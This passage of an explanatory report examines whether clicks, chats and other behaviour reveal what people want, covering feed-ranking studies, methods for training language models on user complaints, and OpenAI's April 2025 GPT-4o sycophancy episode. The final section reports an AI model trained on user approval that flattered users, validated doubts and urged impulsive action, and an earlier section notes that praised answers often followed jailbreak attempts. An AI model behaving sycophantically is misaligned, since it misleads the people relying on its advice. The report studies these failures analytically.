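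Another objection is that it is circular to explain choices by a preference inferred from those same choices. Vredenburgh (2020) replies in *A unificationist defence of revealed preferences* that this objection relies on the wrong view of explanation. On her view, a theory can explain choices by showing that many of them fit one pattern, without identifying what caused each one.

*Some Thoughts on the Principle of Revealed Preference* argues that economic models can't avoid mental preferences, and that economists should consider models in which a choice can reflect something other than a preference for the thing chosen. Revealed preference theory remains influential among economists, and Beck (2024), in *The Specter of Revealed Preference Theory*, finds it surprising that the theory has lasted so long under such criticism.

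The two sides are partly discussing different uses of click data. If a company only wants to predict which link people will click on next, patterns in past clicks may be all it needs, and the defenders' case is strong. If it wants to know which link would serve people best, it has to assume that their clicks reflect their interests, which the defenders' arguments about prediction and explanation don't establish. Thoma's concession matters for both uses, since the robot in the supermarket failed to describe the options as the person saw them.

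### When choices are a poor guide to interests

Dismissing choices altogether would be just as wrong. *How are Preferences Revealed?* (Beshears, Choi and colleagues, 2008) gives the example of a ten-year-old who reveals a perfectly good preference by picking chocolate ice cream over vanilla, without needing to reflect on it. The paper identifies five conditions that make choices less trustworthy. The last column of this table applies them to interaction logs.

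| Warning sign | Example from economics | Possible example from a log |
|---|---|---|
| Passive choice | Staying in whatever pension scheme the employer picked | Watching the next video because it started by itself |
| Complexity | Choosing among thousands of investment funds | Picking the better of two long answers about tax |
| Little experience | Deciding how much to save for retirement | Asking a chatbot whether to leave a marriage |
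| Marketing | Paying high fees for a fund identical to a cheap one | Clicking on a sponsored result |
| Costs and benefits at different times | Putting off saving | Scrolling at midnight before an early shift |

Passive choice can have a large effect. Beshears and colleagues describe four American companies that changed how employees joined their retirement savings plans. When employees had to sign up, 25–43% had joined after six months. When the companies enrolled them automatically and let them leave, 86–96% were in the plan. An economist who took enrolment as a sign of what employees wanted would have concluded that most didn't want the plan under the first system and that most did under the second.

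Timing can make the same person's choices contradict each other. Suppose a task takes 4 units of effort and brings 6 units of benefit the next day, and a person gives half weight to anything that happens after today. Planning a week ahead, they halve both numbers, and the task seems worth doing (3 − 2 = +1). On the day, they halve only the benefit, and the task no longer seems worth doing (3 − 4 = −1). They will keep planning to do the task and keep putting it off. Both the plan and the delay are revealed preferences, and we can't tell from the behaviour which one to respect.

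Beshears and colleagues suggest several ways to get closer to people's real interests. Researchers can look at what people choose when there is no default. When one company required new employees to say yes or no to its savings plan, the enrolment rate was between the rates under opt-in and automatic enrolment. Researchers can also give more weight to the choices of experienced people. New credit card holders pay four times as much in fees as those who have had a card for years, and someone who has just paid a fee is a third less likely to pay it the following month. The early fees look much more like mistakes than a preference for paying late. For chatbots, this would mean giving more weight to what people choose after months of use. But people learn from experience only if they find out how their choices turned out, and a user who follows bad advice may never learn that it was bad.

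Beshears and colleagues also argue for giving some weight to what people say about their own choices. At one company, two thirds of the employees surveyed said they were saving too little. A third of those planned to save more within two months, but almost none did. Economists have traditionally ignored such statements because, unlike choices, they have no consequences. Beshears and colleagues agree that nobody should take them at face value, but think it would be strange to work out someone's interests without considering that person's own view. A later section discusses whether asking people to reflect gives better answers.

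A strong practical reason to respect people's choices anyway is that whoever decides which ones are mistakes may be arrogant, biased or corrupt. Beshears and colleagues would pick leaving consumers to decide over government paternalism "without hesitation" if they had to choose between the two. They think governments should offer advice only when different measures of people's interests mostly agree, and should leave people free to ignore it. A chatbot company that overruled its users' requests because it claimed to know their true interests would raise the same worry.

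### The host and the bowl of crisps

Many people feel they spend too long on social media, and they often blame companies for putting profit first. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, show that the problem could arise even if a company cared only about its users' happiness. They compare such a company to a kind host whose guest empties a bowl of crisps. The host refills it, assuming the guest loves crisps, when the guest was hoping someone would take the bowl away.

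In their model, each user has an impulsive self and a considered self. The considered self decides whether to visit the platform, and after each item has a probability *q* of still being interested. But each item also has a probability *p* of hooking the impulsive self, which then moves straight on to the next one. Kleinberg and colleagues call *p* the "moreishness" of the content. If an item is worth *v* on average to an interested user, and *W* is what the user could gain by doing something else in that time, then

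expected session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

expected benefit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

The first part of each formula covers the items the user wants to see. The second covers the items the user sees after the considered self wants to stop but the impulsive self keeps going. If the expected benefit is negative, the considered self stays away and both figures are zero.

Suppose *v* is 2 and *W* is 1:

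| Content | q | p | Items per session | Benefit to the user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.8 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Interesting for longer | 0.89 | 0 | 9 | 9 |
| More moreish | 0.8 | 0.8 | 9 | 1 |
| More moreish still | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0 (the user quits) | 0 |

A platform that recorded only session length would see the same rise from 5 items to 9 in the second and third rows, although the user's benefit almost doubles in one case and falls by four fifths in the other. If the platform can change only the moreishness, and keeps raising it for as long as sessions get longer, it will reach the point where the user gains nothing from visiting. Any further increase makes the user quit suddenly, even though session length had been rising until then.

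Moreish content isn't always bad for people. Kleinberg and colleagues also consider content that becomes more enjoyable as it becomes more moreish. For this content, longer sessions can at first mean happier users, and the harm begins only later. They compare kinds of content to foods at a party, where a host can safely keep refilling the salad bowl but not every other bowl. Session length alone can't show which kind of content a platform is offering.

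The model shows what could happen but doesn't measure how often it does. It also counts only the considered self's view as the user's real preference. This is a normative assumption of the kind Armstrong and Mindermann described, and it won't suit everyone. A person who plans every evening down to the minute might be better off acting on impulse more often.

### What Twitter users said they wanted

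In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) tested whether Twitter, now X, showed people what they said they wanted. Twitter ranked posts by predicting whether a user would reply, repost, linger or engage in other ways. Users could switch to a feed of the latest posts from accounts they followed.

Over two weeks in February 2023, the researchers recruited 806 American users, who could take part up to four times and completed 1,730 surveys. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's algorithm had chosen for each person, and covered the screen so the person couldn't read them yet. At the same time, the researchers collected the ten latest tweets from the accounts the person followed. They then showed each person both sets, usually mixed in random order, and asked whether the person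 wanted to see more tweets like each one (1 for yes, 0 for indifferent, −1 for no), how it made them feel, and whether it was political.

| | Latest tweets | Algorithm's choice |
|---|---|---|
| Wanted to see tweets like this (average, all tweets) | 0.507 | 0.526 |
| Wanted to see tweets like this (average, political tweets) | 0.519 | 0.465 |
| Hostile to the reader's political opponents or allies | 8.5% | 11.6% |

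Overall, people liked the algorithm's tweets very slightly more than those in the plain feed, but they liked its political tweets 0.18 standard deviations less than the plain feed's. The algorithm also picked angrier tweets, particularly about politics, where readers saw 0.75 standard deviations more anger. After reading its choices, people felt somewhat worse about their political opponents and slightly better about their own side.

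Twitter's own experiments had found that people spent more time on the site with the algorithm's feed, so by that measure they preferred it. When asked, however, they reported hardly any preference for it overall, and on politics they preferred the plain feed. The gap is modest. Even the algorithm's political tweets averaged well above zero, so people wanted to see more of them far more often than not. The comparison with followed accounts is also imperfect, because the algorithm influences whom people follow.

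Milli and colleagues then built a third feed for each person from the ten tweets, out of about twenty, that the person had most wanted to see, with ties broken at random. This feed was less angry, less partisan and less hostile than the algorithm's, and people reported feeling happier after reading its tweets. But nearly all of the fall in partisan content came from removing tweets by the other side. The tweets people wanted to see were less hostile towards their own side than the algorithm's were, but about as hostile towards the other side.

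A platform that gave people what they said they wanted might make their feeds more pleasant but also more one-sided. Researchers found one possible way around this: when two tweets tied, they favoured the one without hostility to political opponents. This greatly reduced hostile content without showing people more from their own side, but it also added a preference for civility that the users hadn't expressed.

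The third feed was an exploratory simulation, and it could choose from only about twenty tweets, half of which the algorithm had already picked. With millions to choose from, it might have found polite tweets from the other side that people were glad to read. The participants were also younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users overall, and nobody used the new feed long enough to show whether they would have kept using it.

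### Some clicks mean more than others

A newer study, *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026), suggests that the answer depends on the kind of click. The researchers collected feeds from 715 American users of X in September and October 2024 and had a language model label the posts with the 19 values in Schwartz's theory. They compared how each person ranked the values with how often the values appeared in posts from accounts the person followed. The average correlation was 0.30, so people tended to follow accounts that shared their priorities. But the correlation between people's rankings and the values the algorithm promoted from among those posts was −0.15 overall, −0.23 for Democrats and −0.04 for Republicans.

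The researchers also looked at what people did in the 24 hours after the feeds were collected:

| Correlation with the person's own values | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Posts they reposted | 0.41 | 0.28 |
| Posts they liked | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| Posts they replied to | −0.07 | 0.06 |

Reposts and likes were fairly good signs of what people valued, while replies were close to useless. This makes sense if people often reply to argue. They may reply about as often to posts they can't stand as to posts they agree with, so a reply barely changes the odds that they share a post's values. Yet X gives a predicted reply up to 27 times as much weight as a predicted like. Epstein and colleagues suggest that this could create a loop, in which people argue with posts that offend their values and the algorithm shows them more of those posts.

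The researchers haven't shown that the loop exists. The figures on likes, reposts and replies come from only 961 actions by 149 people, and fewer than 7% of those actions were replies. In a repeat of the main study, the algorithm's choices again clashed with Democrats' values but aligned very slightly with Republicans'. To test the explanation, researchers would need to change how much weight the algorithm gives replies for a random group of users and see whether those users' feeds move closer to what they say they value.

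## How are language models trained on user conversations, and does it work?

Chatbot users are often clearer about what they think of an answer than people replying to a post on X, where a reply can express agreement or disgust. Suppose Ana asks a chatbot what will happen to her pension if she leaves her job at the hospital, and gets 400 words about accrual rates and deferred benefits. She types "shorter, and no jargon", rejecting the answer and explaining how to improve it.

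The chatbot can use her message to write a better answer straight away. But the model doesn't change, so the next nurse who asks about pensions may get the same 400 words. Researchers have found several ways to turn messages like Ana's into lasting changes, and they mostly report that the changes improve the models. It is harder to tell how much of the improvement comes from the users.

### Finding the complaints

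Developers first have to find the messages that contain feedback, and estimates of how common these are differ widely, even within the same collection of chats, WildChat. Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, used GPT-4o to sort user messages, and it labelled 26.5% as new attempts at an earlier request with some feedback and only 1.25% as praise. Shi, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *WildFeedback*, also used GPT-4o, and found signs of satisfaction or dissatisfaction in about 13% of the conversations that had more than one exchange. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, read 34 conversations themselves and found feedback in the user's second message in 30 of them.

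The estimates differ partly because the researchers defined feedback differently. Liu and colleagues count "Could you label y-axis in this plot?" as feedback, since it implies that the first plot fell short. Someone else might see it as the next step in the work.

Software also misses a lot of feedback. When Liu and colleagues tested GPT-4o-mini on conversations they had labelled by hand, it found 36% of the feedback, and 61% of the messages it flagged were feedback. The larger GPT-4o did better in a check by Shi and colleagues, agreeing with human experts about as well as the experts agreed with each other.

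### Rewriting the rejected answer

Shi and colleagues used the complaints they found to build WildFeedback, a set of 20,281 preference pairs. With Ana's message, the method would work like this:

1. GPT-4o flags the message as a sign of dissatisfaction and summarises what she wanted, perhaps as "prefers short answers in plain language".
2. It answers her original question again, with the summary as a standing instruction and a reminder to keep the response safe.
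3. The dataset stores her question with the new answer marked as preferred and the 400-word answer marked as rejected.

The researchers then trained smaller models on the preferred answers, and after that on the pairs, using direct preference optimization, the method that the ThoughtTrace team later applied to users' private notes. It adjusts the model to reduce

loss = −log σ(β × [log(P_new(preferred) ÷ P_old(preferred)) − log(P_new(rejected) ÷ P_old(rejected))])

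P_old is the probability that the model would have written an answer before this stage of training, and P_new is the probability now. σ(z) is 1/(1 + e^(−z)), the curve that reward models use, and β controls how sharply the model responds to each pair. At the start, the two probabilities are equal, so the bracket is 0 and the loss is 0.69. If β is 0.1 and training makes the short answer ten times as likely and the long one a tenth as likely, the bracket is log 100, or 4.6, and the loss falls to 0.49.

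This formula doesn't include Ana's own words. The model learns from every difference between the two answers, including ones she never asked for. If GPT-4o's version is also friendlier or more accurate, the model will tend to become friendlier or more accurate too.

To find out what the users had contributed, Shi and colleagues trained the same models on UltraFeedback, a popular dataset with no user complaints. GPT-4o wrote two answers to each prompt in the dataset and picked the better one. The table shows length-corrected win rates on AlpacaEval 2, a test of 805 questions with GPT-4 Turbo as the judge.

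| Model | Before training | After WildFeedback | After UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi 3 | 24.3% | 34.9% | 32.5% |
| LLaMA 3 | 22.9% | 34.2% | 32.2% |
| Qwen 2 | 28.7% | 39.4% | 40.6% |

Both datasets improved every model by 8 to 12 points. The dataset based on users did about two points better than the other for two of the models and one point worse for the third. Most of the improvement therefore didn't depend on users' complaints.

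WildFeedback had a clearer advantage on 540 requests from other dissatisfied WildChat users. LLaMA 3 trained on it beat LLaMA 3 trained on UltraFeedback 45.5% of the time and lost 38.8% of the time. When the judge also received a summary of what each user had wanted, the win rate rose to 50.8%. But GPT-4o wrote the summaries, wrote the training answers to fit such summaries, and judged the results. If it consistently misread what users wanted, answers that fit the misreading would have counted as wins.

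### Using a person's history

Jin, Xu and colleagues also rewrite rejected answers, but they add a description of the user. A model summarises the person's habits and preferences from their past conversations. If Ana has asked for plain language in several chats, her description will mention it. The model being trained learns to connect such descriptions with the kind of answer the person prefers.

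Their second method works even if the user never complains. The model writes 64 answers to a request, and a reward model scores each one using the user's description. The highest- and lowest-scoring answers then form a preference pair. If Ana asked about notice periods, accepted the first answer and left, her request would still produce training data, but the preference in it would be the reward model's prediction of what she would have liked.

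Jin and colleagues tested both methods on Llama-3.1-8B, using later conversations from 100 WildChat users. OpenAI's o3 compared each new answer with ChatGPT's original and judged which one the user would rate higher. The untrained model won 32.5% of the time. Training on rewrites produced without the users' complaints raised this to 46.3%, and training on rewrites guided by the complaints raised it to 52.0%, so the complaints accounted for 5.7 points of the 19.5-point gain. Training with rewards that used the descriptions gave a win rate of 51.3%, compared with 47.9% for rewards that ignored them. The descriptions helped more when o3 judged only how well an answer suited the person (61.0% against 52.7%).

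Ten people who each judged 50 answers preferred the trained models to the original Llama about 73% of the time. The researchers had recruited them separately from the WildChat users, so they were judging answers meant for other people.

Quality filtering mattered far more than any of these choices. The researchers discarded a rewrite if a reward model scored it below the original, and removed low-quality examples in other ways. Rewriting improved the results by only 2.5 points without filtering and by more than 20 with it. The filter removes harmful and confused feedback, but it also excludes a user's complaint unless a reward model scores the new answer at least as high as the original. If the reward model gave longer answers higher scores, the filter would tend to remove complaints like Ana's.

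### What the model would have written in hindsight

Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, do without a second answer. They take the answer that the user received and calculate how likely the model was to write each word of it. Then they calculate this again with the follow-up added to the prompt, labelled as a future message from the user that should guide the answer. For each word, the training signal is

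A = log [P(word | conversation, follow-up, earlier words) ÷ P(word | conversation, earlier words)]

(Strictly, the model works with tokens, which are words or parts of words.)

Suppose the model gave "accrual" a probability of 0.30 at the point where it appeared in the answer to Ana, but gives it 0.03 when her next message, "shorter, and no jargon", is included in the input. Then A is log(0.03 ÷ 0.30), or −2.3, and training makes the word less likely in answers to similar questions. If the probability of "pension" rises from 0.60 to 0.66, A is +0.1, and training makes it slightly more likely. The researchers call this self-distillation because the model learns to imitate what it would have written with the user's next message in its input.

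In one example, a user asks for a draft email to be made more formal, and words such as "Hey" and "Quick" get strongly negative scores. In another, the user follows an email request with an unrelated arithmetic problem, and the scores stay close to zero. This is useful because many follow-ups in real chats just change the subject.

The researchers also prove that, if users respond to answers and the model takes their messages into account in certain idealised ways, adding up A over a whole answer gives the user's hidden reward for it, minus a normalising term. The proof therefore needs a theory of how people's behaviour reflects what they want, just as inferences from clicks do.

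They trained Qwen3-8B on 14,000 conversations from WildFeedback, which contain about 50,000 follow-ups, and then repeated the training with 14,000 random conversations from WildChat:

| Test | Before | After WildFeedback chats | After random chats |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2 (general requests) | 49.3 | 51.9 | 50.7 |
| IFEval (obeying exact instructions) | 83.9 | 85.0 | 84.5 |
| Arena-Hard (maths and coding) | 14.0 | 15.5 | 13.4 |
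| Arena-Hard (creative writing) | 13.7 | 16.2 | 14.0 |
| MMLU-Pro (knowledge) | 62.5 | 63.3 | 62.4 |

The gains are small but consistent for chats chosen for their feedback, and smaller for random ones. A smaller model, Qwen3-4B, improved from 37.9 to 46.1 on AlpacaEval 2 but lost 1.2 points on maths and coding. Training it to imitate the answers in the logs instead lowered its AlpacaEval score to 18.9, so imitating old ChatGPT answers can't explain the improvement.

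Kleine Buening and colleagues also adapted models to individuals, and the results look far more impressive. After 50 exchanges with a user who liked concise, casual, beginner-friendly answers, the trained model beat the original in over 85% of comparisons. But the user was Qwen3-8B following a description of those preferences, and Qwen3-8B also judged the results. A simulated user like this has fixed preferences and keeps giving feedback about them, whereas a real user's preferences may change with the situation. For example, Ana may want a short answer about her pension on Monday and a thorough one on Thursday, when she has to fill in the form.

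### How far should one complaint spread?

Ana's complaint may be a poor guide to what other people want. When Jin, Xu and colleagues had a model describe the preferences of 5,000 WildChat users, 36% seemed to prefer concise answers and 50% expansive ones. 24% seemed to want explanations for beginners and 60% expert knowledge. A developer who made every answer shorter and simpler because of messages like Ana's could easily annoy more users than they pleased.

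Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, used a model to classify whether complaints in real chats should apply to everyone who asks the same question. The model put only 47.9% in that category, and a human reviewer agreed with 86% of a sample of its classifications. In the paper's example, a user asks for a pasta recipe and then says it should be vegan, but the first recipe may have been perfectly good.

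In *Different Feedback, Different Updates*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2026) try to separate two kinds of feedback, fixes and refinements, before training. A language model splits each message into parts and labels a part as a "fix" if every fully correct answer to the original request would have to satisfy it. Otherwise, the part is a refinement for particular cases. The system builds fixes into the model's normal behaviour, while a second component learns when a refinement is worth adding.

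The same words can be a fix or a refinement, depending on the original request. If Ana had asked for three sentences and received 400 words, "shorter" would be a fix. She hadn't mentioned length, so it is probably a refinement, and so is "no jargon". The distinction is sensible, but the model has to infer what the original request required, and people often leave that unsaid.

### Steering a model without training it

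A developer could also confine Ana's preferences to Ana. Wang, Lizhanhao and colleagues (2026), in *UPSHIFT*, do this without changing the model's parameters at all. As a model writes, each of its layers represents the text as a long list of numbers, called activations. The researchers record these for the chatbot's first answer in a conversation and for a later answer that takes the user's feedback into account. They subtract the first list from the second and average the differences over all of a person's conversations:

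v = average of (activations for the later answer − activations for the first answer)

When the same person asks something new, they add a small multiple of v to the model's activations as it writes.

Suppose the list had only two numbers, and the differences in three conversations were (−2, +3), (−2, −1) and (−2, −2). The average is (−2, 0), because the first number changed by the same amount each time, while the changes in the second depended on the topic and cancelled out. If Ana asks for shorter answers about pensions, recipes and her son's homework, averaging should preserve her preference for short answers and remove most of the effect of the topics.

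Wang and colleagues call their main assumption the implicit-preference hypothesis:

average of [R(next answer) − R(previous answer)] > 0, when the user has given feedback

R is the user's satisfaction with an answer to the original request. The researchers interpret the formula to mean that users, on average, intervene to get a more satisfying answer. Taken literally, it also requires the next answer to be more satisfying on average, and a model can misunderstand what a user asks for. The assumption seems reasonable for a message like Ana's. It is doubtful when a follow-up adds a new task, and the researchers acknowledge that conversations often continue for such reasons. They also warn that people may be more satisfied with flattering or overconfident answers.

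The researchers tested UPSHIFT on 40 simulated users, which a language model played using public LinkedIn profiles. Each simulated user had 60 conversations with the chatbot. DeepSeek-V4-Pro then read the user's profile and judged new answers on ten other topics. The researchers converted its choices into Elo ratings, which are also used to rank chess players. With the best settings, Qwen3-8B's rating rose from 1364 to 1605 and Qwen3-32B's from 1342 to 1592. On the usual Elo scale, a model with a lead of about 240 points wins roughly 80% of comparisons.

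For five of the users, the researchers compared steering based on the person's own conversations with steering based on someone else's. The person's own conversations worked better by 32 to 105 points, depending on the model and settings. This gap and the 240 points come from different sets of comparisons, so subtracting one from the other isn't valid. But the gap is much smaller, which suggests that much of the improvement would have pleased almost any of the simulated users.

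The profiles listed jobs and education but not what kind of answers each person preferred, so the preferences in this test were a language model's guesses about what, for example, an accountant with that background would want. The result shows that UPSHIFT can pick up a consistent pattern of feedback, but not that real people's feedback is as consistent.

### Does it help to know what the user objected to?

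A complaint tells a developer that an answer failed, and often why. Liu, Zhang and Choi tested whether the reason is useful. They had GPT-4o-mini write new answers for 20,000 conversations in which a user had complained. In one version it could read the old answer and the complaint, and in the other it had only the original request. They then trained two small models from 2023, Vicuna-7B and Mistral-7B, on the new answers, and GPT-4 scored the results on two tests. MT-Bench consists of 80 fairly short questions that people wrote for the purpose. The researchers used 500 questions from WildBench, which are longer, more complex requests from real users. These are the scores after training on WildChat:

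| New answers used for training | MT-Bench, Vicuna | MT-Bench, Mistral | WildBench, Vicuna | WildBench, Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.09 | 3.09 | 26.0 | −19.0 |
| Written from the request alone | 6.38 | 5.77 | 28.0 | 51.7 |
| Written with the complaint in view | 6.86 | 6.32 | 23.4 | 31.8 |

Using the complaint improved results on the short questions but worsened them on the long ones. Vicuna scored lower on WildBench than it had before any training. With chats from LMSYS-Chat-1M, using the complaints again lowered both models' WildBench scores, and it raised Vicuna's MT-Bench score but not Mistral's.

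Liu and colleagues suggest that WildBench requests already spell out what the user wants. A model that has learned to satisfy unstated wishes may follow such instructions less closely. If trained on enough messages like Ana's, it might shorten a report for someone who asked for every detail.

They also found problems with learning from praise. In LMSYS-Chat-1M, many of the prompts that led to praise were attempts to get the model to break its safety rules, and users praised it to encourage it to continue. A developer who rewarded every praised answer would therefore reward some that broke those rules.

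These results seem to conflict with those of Jin, Xu and colleagues, who found that complaints made rewrites more useful. But Jin and colleagues filtered the rewrites heavily and trained on pairs of answers, while Liu and colleagues trained on all the new answers as examples to imitate. Complaints may help only if the training data is filtered first.

### Can the judges tell?

Another possibility is that the judges got it wrong. If a judge isn't told that Ana wanted a short answer, it may well pick a long one. In one of Liu and colleagues' comparisons, a reward model chose between the two kinds of new answer to LMSYS requests. It picked the answer written with the user's complaint in view 48% of the time when it was also given the complaint, and 19% of the time when it wasn't.

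Don-Yehiya and colleagues argue that such judges hide the value of feedback. They took good answers to 500 difficult questions and planted errors in them, for example by swapping a cause with its effect or deleting an essential detail. Then they asked models to improve the damaged answers, with or without feedback explaining how to fix the error. Feedback raised the share of errors fixed from 86.3% to 95.6% for Gemini 3 Flash and from 42.7% to 77.9% for the much smaller Qwen3-8B. For complaints from real chats, it raised the share from 70% to 89% for Gemini and from 26% to 53% for Qwen.

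Models unsurprisingly do better at fixing a problem after someone has explained the solution. In some cases, only the answer written with feedback had fixed the problem. Gemini 3.1 Pro judged these answers against the ones written without feedback, and should have picked the corrected version every time. For planted errors, it did so in 55% of cases with Gemini 3 Flash's answers and 81% with Qwen's. For real complaints, the figures were 34% and 54%. A separate analysis of the answers to planted errors found that models working without feedback made more changes of style, and the judge seems to have favored those changes.

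The results for real chats are less certain than those for planted errors, because the model that judged whether each answer had fixed the problem agreed strongly with a human annotator on the planted errors but only slightly more than chance in real chats. Don-Yehiya and colleagues also didn't train any models on the revisions they studied. Their findings could explain why the reward model in Liu and colleagues' study chose the wrong answers. They don't explain as easily why training on complaints lowered scores on WildBench, where the questions had no later complaints for a judge to overlook.

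Nearly all the results in this field rely on language models as judges. A small improvement on AlpacaEval might mean that a model has learned to correct its mistakes, or to write in a style that GPT-4 Turbo rates highly.

### Correcting for users who don't react

Most people who dislike an answer don't explain why, and most who like one don't mention it. Developers can look for quieter signs, such as whether the user copied the answer. But people copy some kinds of answer much more often than others. Suppose 1,000 users get an answer containing code, another 1,000 get one in prose, and each kind satisfies half of them:

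| | Code | Prose |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfied users | 500 | 500 |
| Share of satisfied users who copy | 20% | 5% |
| Copies in the log | 100 | 25 |
| Copies ÷ share who copy | 500 | 500 |

Counting copies would make code look four times as popular. A model trained on those counts might answer in code when a paragraph would be enough. Dividing the counts by the copying rates restores the true figures.

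The log alone doesn't show what share of satisfied users copy a response. A hundred copies could come from 500 satisfied users who copy 20% of the time, from 200 who copy half the time, or from 1,000 who copy 10% of the time. A developer could estimate the rates by asking a random sample of users, including those who copied nothing, whether they were satisfied. The estimate has to be precise when few people copy. If the true rate for prose is 5%, a developer who estimates 4% would infer 625 satisfied users from the 25 copies instead of 500, and one who estimates 6% would infer 417.

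Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment*, propose a method called ImplicitRM, which tries to estimate satisfaction and the tendency to copy at the same time. It treats a copy as the product of two hidden facts:

copied = satisfied × active

Each fact is 1 if true and 0 if not, where "active" means that the user is someone who would copy this kind of answer if they liked it. Users therefore fall into four groups, and only those who are both satisfied and active show up in the log. If *p* is the probability that a user is satisfied and *t* is the probability that they are active, then

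P(satisfied | didn't copy) = p(1 − t) ÷ (1 − pt)

For code, this is 0.5 × 0.8 ÷ 0.9, or 44%, which matches the 400 satisfied users among the 900 who copied nothing. For prose it is 49%. A system that counted everyone who didn't copy as dissatisfied would be wrong about nearly half of them.

ImplicitRM starts with rough estimates of *p* and *t* for each answer, uses them to work out how likely the user is to belong to each group, improves the estimates, and repeats. The researchers prove that this gives an unbiased measure of preference if the group probabilities are correct. That is a strong condition, because the log alone isn't enough to separate *p* from *t*, and more data of the same kind won't help. To separate them, the method has to rely on the structure of its model or on outside information.

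ImplicitRM did well in the researchers' own tests, which used three datasets of rated answers. They hid the ratings and simulated which answers users would have copied. On HelpSteer, a dataset about helpfulness, ImplicitRM's predictions explained 31% of the variation in the hidden ratings. The best of the other methods explained 28%, and treating every uncopied answer as disliked explained 12%. ImplicitRM also came first on the other two datasets. But because the copying was simulated, these tests can't show how well the method would work with real users, who also copy answers for reasons other than liking them, such as to show a colleague an absurd mistake.

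### Reading the mouse

In *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference*, Chang, Gomez and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of preference that don't require users to do anything extra. They cite an estimate that only 1–3% of users ever click a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. They paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk to ask chatbots about topics from Wikipedia, recorded the workers' mouse movements, and used their webcams to estimate where they were looking. In 695 comparisons, the workers saw two answers side by side and chose the better one.

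A reward model given only the text predicted people's choices 55% of the time, barely better than chance. The answers all came from capable models, so the differences between them were often small. Adding mouse data raised the accuracy to 63%, adding gaze data raised it to 61%, and adding both raised it to 64%. People tended to spend longer on the answer they preferred and to read further into it. The mouse data was most informative for long answers, because people had to scroll to read them.

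The 64% accuracy may be a little too high, because the researchers picked the 50 most useful measurements using all 695 comparisons, including those they then used for testing. Without that step, accuracy was 61%.

They also used the predicted choices to train eight small models, and GPT-4.1-mini scored the answers from 1 to 10. Training on predictions from the text alone raised the average score by 0.12 points. Adding mouse data to the predictions increased the gain to 0.35, but adding gaze data as well reduced it to 0.19. Training on the workers' own stated choices raised the score by only 0.11, though the researchers used a slightly different training method for those, so the comparison isn't quite fair.

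These workers had agreed to the recording and had to spend at least 90 seconds on each topic. At home, Ana might leave the mouse on a paragraph because it interests her, she can't understand it, or one of her children has called her away. Chang and colleagues warn that their results could encourage companies to track people's mouse or eye movements without consent.

### What do the models learn?

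So far, researchers have mainly shown that models can learn style, format and how to complete a task from conversations. The WildFeedback team's annotators recorded that users were most often dissatisfied because an answer needed revision or contained factual errors. The preferences that Jin, Xu and colleagues counted among WildChat users were about expertise, length, tone and structure. The simulated user who was easy to please in the self-distillation study wanted concise, casual and simple answers.

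These are worthwhile things to learn, and a chatbot that gave Ana a short, clear answer the first time would be better. But none of these tests measures people's values. AlpacaEval, Arena-Hard and WildBench measure whether a judge thinks an answer is good. The closest to a test of values is PKU-SafeRLHF, one of the datasets used for ImplicitRM. Its annotators rated how harmful answers were on a severity scale, so the ratings contain no information about what any particular user cares about. Shi and colleagues nonetheless write that datasets like theirs "better reflect actual human values".

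A real test could start from people's answers to Schwartz's questionnaire and check whether training a model on a person's chats makes it better at helping with decisions in which their values conflict, including decisions that never came up in the chats. In these studies, as with ThoughtTrace, nobody asked the people who wrote the complaints whether they preferred the new model.

Ana's message shows that she wanted a short, plain answer about her pension, but not whether she cares about the money for her own sake or her children's. If she had objected that the answer was discouraging, the same methods could have trained the model to sound more hopeful, regardless of the state of her pension.

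## What goes wrong when user approval becomes the training target?

If leaving the hospital would cost Ana much of her pension, she might give a thumbs-up to an answer that played this down and a thumbs-down to an accurate one. Training on many such ratings could make a chatbot sycophantic, meaning that it flatters people or agrees with them when it should correct them. OpenAI released a model with this problem in April 2025, when 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

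### The GPT-4o update

On Friday 25 April, OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o, one of ChatGPT's models. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday the company could see something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

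OpenAI trains its models with several reward signals, such as whether answers are correct, whether they are safe and whether users like them. The April update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and changed how the model used memory and more recent data. OpenAI's "early assessment" was that each change had looked beneficial by itself, but that together they may have made the model sycophantic. The company believes the changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

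An invented example shows how this could happen without a fault in the main signal:

| | Accurate answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|
| Main reward | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| User rating | 0.4 | 0.9 |
| Total if ratings count for 20% | 0.88 | 0.66 |
| Total if ratings count for 50% | 0.70 | 0.75 |

Training would favour the accurate answer if ratings counted for 20% and the flattering one if they counted for half.

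OpenAI's checks didn't stop it from releasing a sycophantic model. The automated test results looked good, but none of the tests used to decide on a release measured sycophancy. In an A/B test, the small number of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI went ahead because of the users' reactions, and later called this the wrong decision.

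User approval had therefore been used both in training the model and in deciding whether to release it, and a test based on approval is unlikely to catch a fault that users approve of.

Afterwards, OpenAI said it would add tests for sycophancy, let some volunteers try updates early, and treat problems with a model's personality or reliability as reasons to block a release even when the ratings looked good. In a shorter statement a few days earlier, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI had blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to give much more weight to users' long-term satisfaction.

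### What can outsiders check?

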